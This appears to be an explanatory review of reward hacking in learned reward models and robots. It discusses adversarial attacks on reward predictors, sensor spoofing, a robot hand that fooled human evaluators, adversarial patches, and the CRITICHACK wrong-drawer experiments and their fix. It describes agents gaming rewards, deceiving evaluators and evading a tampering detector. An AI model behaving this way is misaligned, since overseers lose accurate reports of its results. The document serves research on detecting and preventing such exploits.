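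Training a reward predictor against one kind of manipulation often gives it little protection against others. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) found this in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, which tested reward predictors and search engines' ranking models against several kinds of manipulation, including misspellings, word swaps chosen with the help of the model's gradient, and irrelevant sentences inserted into a text. Training against several kinds at once worked best, and sometimes protected against an attack better than a defence specialised for it. It also reduced exploitation when a language model later trained on the predictor's scores. They warn that a model can look more robust than it is if the attacker's search is too short. Their own attacks tried 256 variants at each of up to 512 steps.

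*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) pairs the attacker with an auditor that learns to recognise exploitative answers from the reward predictor's internal state. An attacker trained only to cheat on programming tasks also became more flattering, and an auditor trained in one domain helped suppress exploits in others. The auditor's result is encouraging because a defence that works across domains needs fewer examples of each exploit. But the auditor is also a learned model, so a policy could learn to evade it, as the apple-collecting agent learned to evade the tampering detector.

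Designers who already know which flaw to look for can use less labelled data. Hong and colleagues, for example, built ArtifactReward with about 200 labelled images.

### An obstacle or an expense?

These limits matter more if a reward predictor has to withstand every attack. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, treats weak robustness as a basic obstacle to AI safety. Many safety plans rely on one model to train or check another, and the essay predicts that the model under training will exploit its checker. It rates the risk as high for training on a learned reward predictor, where the optimiser's only objective is a higher score.

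According to the essay, no known machine learning system for a non-trivial task had withstood a well-resourced attack. Its most striking example is KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any person. An opponent trained with less than 14% of KataGo's computing power beat it in 97% of games. KataGo should have been hard to attack, since it was trained to beat opponents. The essay gives a 20% chance that robustness will be solved before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that it will be solved afterward, and a 35% chance that it will never be solved. "Solved" here means only that nobody could practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe. The essay describes these estimates as subjective, and they are now more than three years old.

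One reply is that a reward predictor only has to be right about what the current policy produces, as long as people keep labelling the policy's outputs during training. When an exploit appears in those outputs, people rate it poorly and training continues. A less robust predictor then requires paying for more labels, though larger models have tended to need fewer. On this view, an exploit that people miss usually makes the product somewhat worse, and companies have a strong incentive to fix it.

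One objection is that, even if much of this is right, correcting the predictor may take too many labels. Suppose it overrates answers with certain combinations of 20 stylistic quirks. A few dozen labels might be enough if the predictor learns from each one which quirk was at fault. But if it has to see each combination separately, it needs up to 1,048,576, and the designer might as well drop the predictor and let people score the outputs directly. The predictor could also need more labels when a policy has to learn skills that its starting model lacks, because the much longer training gives the policy more time to find exploits between labels. Models have also stayed vulnerable after training against deliberate attacks with all the computing power researchers could reasonably use, so it is hard to see why ordinary labelling would do better.

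The experiments partly support both sides. Singh and colleagues' robots needed very few answers, no more than 75 per task. Bukharin and colleagues blocked one kind of attack with 1,000 automatic labels per round, but Tamber and colleagues' results suggest that other kinds would still have worked. Which side is right depends on whether people can recognise the exploit when they see it, and whether they see it before it does lasting harm. When both conditions hold, as with a mug on a table or a garish picture, it seems right to treat robustness as a question of how many labels to collect. The number of labels is irrelevant when a planner could do irreversible damage with an untried plan.

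### What happens with a perfect spoof

Methods that work on the predictor's scores cannot detect a flawless photograph over the lens, and some make the problem worse. When the robot asks its user about the highest-scoring image, the user sees what looks like a diamond and answers yes, and the software adds the photograph to the list of successes. VICE on its own would count the robot's photographs as failures, along with identical images of real diamonds. With 100 success images from the user and 100 images from the robot, the classifier gives photographs and real diamonds the same success probability of 0.50, whatever mixture of the two the robot produced.

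The photograph may even pass an uncertainty test more easily than a real delivery does. Real deliveries leave the diamond at odd angles and in changing light, so an ensemble's predictions will differ slightly, whereas the photograph can show the most typical success in the training set every time. An attacker that looks for inputs on which two predictors disagree would never report the photograph, because both predictors rate it as a success, as would any person who saw only the image.

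Penalizing disagreement among world models could keep an inexperienced robot away from the tape, but only until the robot got the missing data by accident.

Limits on actions can do more, because they don't depend on what the camera shows. In the earlier example, taping up the photograph scored 0.35 more than fetching the diamond. Suppose the starting policy nearly always fetches the diamond and tapes up a photograph once in a million attempts. A policy that always used the tape would incur a KL penalty of *β* × log(1,000,000), or about 13.8*β*. With *β* = 0.1 the penalty is 1.4, which exceeds the 0.35 gain, so the robot goes on fetching diamonds. With *β* = 0.02 it is 0.28, and the robot tapes up the photograph instead. A planner that proposes only familiar skills has similar protection if no recording shows a robot handling tape near a camera. Neither limit would stop a robot that uses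 tape in its normal work, or one whose ordinary reach knocks a loose photograph across the lens.

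## Cases that are both or neither

In the examples of the photograph and the pattern of light, a single error accounts for nearly all of the wrong score. Some experiments have produced failures that are harder to classify, and an engineer who misclassifies one may choose a fix that doesn't work.

### A hand in front of the camera

In 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots on people's comparisons of short video clips. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes one robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

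The robot fooled the human evaluators, and the reward predictor then learned from their mistaken judgements. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) explains that in the project's main experiments, each clip lasted one to two seconds and evaluators typically answered within five seconds. They could also answer "can't tell", which kept the pair of clips out of the training data, but that only helps if the evaluator notices that the view is ambiguous.

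The hand meets one condition for sensor spoofing, because the agent's own action made a failure look like a success. Whether it meets the other, that the relation between the world and the image left its intended range, is less clear. The camera stayed where it was, and any robot that grasps things has to move its hand close to the object. If somebody had taken the object away, the image would probably still have changed. The image did respond poorly to depth, but a single camera has this weakness wherever the hand is. On this reading, the robot took advantage of that weakness without tampering with anything.

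Under the test that Emmons and colleagues propose, however, hovering in front of the object interferes with the observation, because the robot could have held its hand beside the object instead. That would have had the same effect on the object (none) and would have shown the gap between them. Everitt and colleagues loosely describe input tampering as "inappropriately influencing" the information that the reward function has about the state, and people could reasonably disagree about whether the hand's influence is inappropriate.

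The two-error test is hard to apply here because the evaluators and the reward predictor may not have seen the same thing. Christiano and colleagues used small two-layer networks as predictors for their simulated robots, and describe only the Atari predictors as taking images. The grasping robot's predictor may have received an image or a list of positions, and the diagnosis depends on which it received.

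| Input to the reward predictor | What the reference judge would conclude | Main error |
|---|---|---|
| The camera's image | Probably a grasp | Observation error |
| Positions of the hand and the object | No grasp | Predictor error, learned from fooled evaluators |

If the predictor received positions, its input contained evidence that the hand was too far away. It still gave a high score because the people who labelled its training data lacked that evidence.

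OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier for evaluators to judge. This fix works for either row of the table because it makes the image more informative and also corrects the labels for a predictor that never sees the image.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) attributes the hovering hand to inaccurate human feedback, which it distinguishes from a reward predictor that generalises poorly and from reward tampering. This classification is sensible because the evaluators would have kept approving of the hovering hand as long as they saw it from the same angle.

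Lang and colleagues mention the robot hand as an early example of evaluators misreading what they see. In their model, the observation depends only on the state of the world, through a rule the agent can't change. They use the term "deceptive inflation" for a policy that increases how much people overestimate its results, compared with the best policy. The hand fits this description well, and applying it doesn't require deciding whether the robot tampered with the camera.

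### Printed patterns in a real scene

In the late 2010s, researchers showed that physical things could fool image classifiers, as edited image files already could. They printed patterns, put stickers on road signs and made solid objects that a classifier mislabelled from many angles. More recent attacks target models that turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, assume an attacker who sees only images from the beginning of a task and uses them to design a patch that stays the same for the rest of it. The patch significantly lowered success rates in simulation and on real robots. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) ties a single patch to the objects the robot has to handle, and reports strong attacks on five robot policies across four sets of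 tasks.

There is less evidence from real robots. In *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025), a physical robot failed in every tested attempt when the patch was in view, wherever the researchers had put it, but the finding about position comes from three trials. According to the paper, attacks carry over less well to a physical robot because smoothed movements and mechanical slack can absorb some of the wrong decisions.

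None of these attacks requires tampering with the camera. The attacker in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) can place one patch in the robot's field of view, but cannot change the model, its training data, the robot's state or the instruction. The camera accurately records the scene, including the patch, and the model responds with the wrong action.

These patches fool models that choose actions, and an outsider puts them in the scene. A reward predictor that takes camera images could have the same weakness, and then the agent might place the patch itself. If the diamond robot left a printed card next to the empty box and the predictor gave the image a high score, this would be predictor exploitation, like the pattern of light, even though the robot had changed the physical scene.

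It would therefore be a mistake to equate sensor spoofing with physical changes and predictor exploitation with digital ones. All four combinations exist.

| | The observation would mislead the judge | Only the predictor is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Change to a physical scene | Photograph over the lens | Printed card beside the box |
| Change to software or data | Clock function that always returns the same time | Misspelt "six turtles" written into an image |

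A case can also be both, as the crude drawing was. Suppose the robot sticks the card on the lens, so that the camera records only the printed pattern. The robot has clearly tampered with the camera, but the image doesn't show a success. The judge can't see the box and might give a 20% chance that the diamond is in it, because the robot sometimes delivers one. If the predictor scores the image at 0.95, the predictor error is 0.75 and the observation error is 0.20.

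Retraining the predictor would remove most of the error in the score, but the designer would also have to put the lens out of reach to see the box again.

### The wrong drawer

A robot can also earn a high score without touching the camera or producing a strange image. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. If the robot failed but pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out, the attempt counted as a wrong-object failure.

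The reward predictor, Robometer, received the instruction and eight images of each attempt and returned a probability of success. The starting policy had learned only from demonstrations, without any reward. It opened the correct drawer in 17.2% of attempts and the wrong one in 14.1%. The researchers then trained it for 40 rounds of 126 attempts and tested it from 512 fixed starting points. For comparison, they ran the same training with a reward that the simulator calculated from how far the middle drawer had actually opened.

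| Reward used in training | Runs | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, another reward predictor | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True completion | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Each change has a margin of error of about three to five percentage points. Both outcomes rose in all five Robometer runs. An engineer who tracked only the success rate would have seen the robot improving and missed that it was learning to open the wrong drawer just as quickly.

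Robometer's published recipe ends an attempt as soon as the predicted probability of success passes 0.6. In a separate set of drawer attempts, 73% of the successes and 89% of the wrong-object failures passed this threshold.

This case clearly counts as predictor exploitation under the two-error test. The images show the upper drawer open and the middle one closed, so a judge who knows the instruction would mark the attempt as a failure. Robometer gave the starting policy's wrong-object failures an average score of 0.61, all of which is predictor error. The case doesn't look like the blotches of light, though, because the image is an ordinary picture of a robot opening a drawer, and the policy was already producing such pictures before any training on rewards.

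To find the source of the error, Luo and colleagues scored the same images again with different instructions. Asking for a cup instead of a drawer reduced the average score of every outcome to almost zero. But when the instruction named the top drawer, attempts that had opened the middle one scored 0.75, up from 0.68. Robometer's score therefore depended on the kind of action but did not reflect which drawer the instruction named.

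### Why the accuracy figure looked good

The usual check on a reward predictor is its AUROC (area under the ROC curve), the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. A perfect predictor gets 1, and random scoring gets 0.5. Robometer got 0.850 on the starting policy's attempts.

That figure combines two very different comparisons. Of the 424 failures, 72 involved the wrong drawer and 352 were other failures, in which the robot usually made little progress. Robometer got 0.914 when the comparison was with other failures and only 0.539 when it was with wrong-object failures. The overall figure is the average of these, weighted by the number of failures of each kind:

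(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 ≈ 0.850

The easy comparisons count nearly five times as much as the hard ones. Even a predictor that scored every wrong-object failure above every success would still get about 0.76 overall if it did as well as this one on the other failures. An AUROC of 0.850 therefore gives very little information about how the predictor treats the wrong drawer.

Something similar did happen on another drawer layout, with a policy that had already trained against learned rewards. Across attempts by that policy and its trained successors, wrong-object failures tended to score higher than successes, and the AUROC for separating successes from these failures was 0.372. The overall AUROC was still 0.813.

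### Which outcomes grow

Robometer scored successes slightly higher than wrong-object failures on average, but it scored both far above attempts in which the robot achieved nothing. Training replaces low-scoring attempts with higher-scoring ones, so both successes and wrong-object failures became more common.

Luo and colleagues derive this from the formula for training with a KL penalty, in which the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each attempt by e^(*R*/*β*). When *β* is large, so that the reward has little influence, the growth of an outcome *c* depends on a simple difference:

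d ln *p*(*c*) / d(1/*β*) = average score of *c* − average score of all attempts

Outcomes become more common if they score above the average and rarer if they score below it. The average over all attempts at the drawer was 0.32. The following table applies the formula with *β* = 0.5, assuming for simplicity that every attempt gets the average score for its outcome.

| Outcome | Share before training | Average score | Share after training |
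|---|---|---|---|
| Middle drawer opened | 17% | 0.64 | 30% |
| Upper drawer opened instead | 14% | 0.61 | 23% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.18 | 47% |

This rough calculation comes close to the measured result, in which successes rose to about 27% and wrong-object failures to about 25%. However, the formula can only change the proportions of the policy's existing behaviours, while real training also produces new ones.

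On the other drawer layout, the researchers compared the outcome from each starting point before and after training. Over five runs, 302 failures that did not involve the wrong object became successes, and another 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes.

Stronger optimisation can produce a more familiar collapse, because it favours whatever scores highest. In another experiment, the robot could choose only among 24 fixed noise inputs to an unchanging policy. In one run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64, while successes fell from 12 to 4. The same weakness in a predictor can therefore accompany a rising or falling success rate, depending on how strong the optimisation is.

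### A prediction about stacking

According to Luo and colleagues, an outcome becomes more common when it outscores the attempts it can replace, so the average of all attempts isn't always the right comparison. They tested this rule on a task in which the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block and leave a decoy cube alone.

The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position. If it came to favour the decoy's position, it would stack the decoy more often and the target less often. Robometer tended to give higher scores to stacks made from the lower of the two positions. The researchers therefore predicted that, with a decoy of nearly the same red as the target, wrong-object stacks would increase if the decoy was in the lower position but not if the target was.

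| Placement | Prediction | Wrong-object stacks before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-red decoy in the lower position | Increase | 20% | 69% |
| Near-red decoy in the upper position | No increase | 18% | 0% |
| Near-red or blue decoy in the lower position | No increase | 18% | 0% |

All three predictions were correct. The prediction for the last row depended on pooling the scores for both decoys, because the policy chose the same position for either colour. The blue decoy scored poorly, so the target's position was the better choice overall.

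In the middle row, where the decoy was in the upper position, wrong-object stacks scored 0.52 on average, well above the average of 0.34 for all attempts. Training still eliminated them because correct stacks scored higher, at 0.73.

Designers can apply the rule before training. They collect attempts from the starting policy, label the outcomes, score them with the reward predictor and see whether any bad outcome outscores its competitors. This took 120 to 512 attempts in these studies, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. The check was correct in all nine studies where the researchers applied it, and they had made seven of those predictions in advance.

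The check has two weaknesses. Someone has to work out which attempts compete, which was possible here because the policy's preference for positions was easy to see. Someone also has to think of the bad outcome in advance. If the researchers had recorded only successes and failures, they couldn't have told the wrong-drawer attempts from other failures.

### On a physical robot

Luo and colleagues then ran the drawer policies on a real robot arm, with no further training, in a copy of the simulated scene.

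| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failure |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on true completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Each row covers 120 trials. The trained policies' wrong-object rates differ by 14.2 points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25 points, so the direction of the difference is fairly certain but its size isn't. When the researchers scored the starting policy's videos from the real robot, wrong-object failures averaged 0.59 and successes only 0.34.

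The study covers two simulated tasks, with one to eight runs per reward, and the physical trials cover only the drawer. The upper drawer also started partly open, which probably made it an easy mistake. The robots were initially not very good at the task, and under the rule, a large pool of low-scoring failures lets a mediocre exploit score above the average. In the experiments with 24 fixed inputs, wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of 29 settings, so the effect is common in this setup but does not always occur.

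### Putting the other drawers back

The researchers' repair changes the images and leaves Robometer as it is. After each simulated attempt, the software copies the recorded states of the scene and, in the copy, returns every object the instruction doesn't name to its original position. It then redraws the eight images and gives them to the same predictor. If the robot opened the upper drawer, the new images show that drawer where it started, so the robot gets no credit for moving it.

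This reduced the average score for wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. The average for successes barely changed, from 0.64 to 0.61. Training on these scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, nearly identical to the result of training on true completion. In the stacking placement that had gone wrong, success rose from 19% to 82% and wrong-object stacks disappeared. On the physical robot, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials.

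Redrawing the images without moving anything back did not help, which confirms that the reset was responsible. Training on a simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved more than 1 mm, reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512. Of the starting policy's 88 successes, 85 had also nudged another drawer.

Gentler optimisation only slowed the growth of wrong-object failures. A separate classifier trained on the simulator's outcome labels prevented it, but the main reason to use a learned reward predictor is to avoid needing so many labels.

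The re-rendered reward corrects a predictor error with a remedy for sensor spoofing. The usual remedy for a predictor error would be to train Robometer on examples of robots handling the wrong object. The researchers instead changed the observation, which worked because the new images no longer contained the feature that Robometer misjudged. This is possible whenever a designer can identify that feature and remove it without removing the evidence of success.

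The drawback is that the redrawn images deliberately show a scene that never existed, with any damage to unnamed objects removed. If a robot opened the middle drawer and knocked over a vase, the software would redraw the vase upright before passing the image to the predictor. Even a perfect predictor would then give the attempt a high score, so the repair replaces a predictor error with a possible observation error. This did no harm in the drawer task, where the true completion reward also ignored the other drawers, but it could matter for a robot in a home kitchen.

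It also requires a simulator that can reset individual objects. A designer can train in simulation and then use the policy on a real robot, as Luo and colleagues did, but can't score real attempts this way without an accurate model of the scene.

### Does closing one route open the other?

If a designer stops an agent from spoofing its sensors, the agent might exploit the reward predictor instead, or vice versa. The rule about competing outcomes suggests how this could happen. Suppose the diamond robot currently behaves as follows.

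| What the robot does | Share of attempts | Score now | Score once the lens is out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tapes the photograph over the lens | 60% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Makes blotches with the foil | 10% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Delivers the diamond | 10% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Achieves nothing | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.75 | 0.15 |

The blotches currently score below the average, so weak training makes them rarer. Once the lens is out of reach, the average falls to 0.15, well below the blotches' unchanged score, so further training would make them more common. Deliveries score 0.9, so they would increase faster and, with enough training, would probably crowd out the blotches. If the blotches scored 0.95, they would crowd out the deliveries instead.

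A designer who blocks one way of fooling a learned reward can expect other exploits to spread, at least for a while. Whether they last depends on whether they score higher than honest work.

Lang and colleagues show theoretically that an agent can still exploit observation errors after a designer removes every error from the reward predictor. They consider a predictor that has learned from unlimited human comparisons, so it reproduces perfectly how good each attempt looks to people who see only part of what happened. An agent that maximises this predictor's score will maximise appearances. They prove that if the resulting policy isn't truly the best one, it must inflate its apparent results, sacrifice some real performance to make a better impression (which they call "overjustification"), or do both.

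The 2017 experiments fit this account. Christiano and colleagues found that agents could exploit a predictor trained only on early comparisons. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. New comparisons throughout training prevented such exploits, but the grasping robot learned to fool the people making the comparisons. Nobody tested whether the robot would have hovered less often with a worse predictor, so this evidence is only suggestive.

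There is better evidence that trying to protect a reward signal can give an agent another model to exploit. Uesato and colleagues penalised an apple-collecting agent for suspected tampering, and the agent learned to evade the tampering detector.

*CRITICHACK* provides some evidence in the other direction. After the re-rendering removed the reward for opening the wrong drawer, the policies did about as well as those trained on true completion, and the researchers reported no new exploit. However, Robometer's average score rose by 0.127 in these runs, about twice the 0.062 rise under true completion, although success increased by the same amount in both. The extra score may come from successes that are easier to recognise, or from failures that the predictor overrates in some way nobody has labelled. Training also stopped after 40 rounds, and a longer run could have found new exploits.

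None of these experiments gave an agent both routes and then closed one, so how often agents switch is unknown. A direct test would need a robot that can both cover its camera and arrange misleading objects in front of it. Researchers would block one option at a time and compare how often the robot used the other with how often a robot with both options used it.
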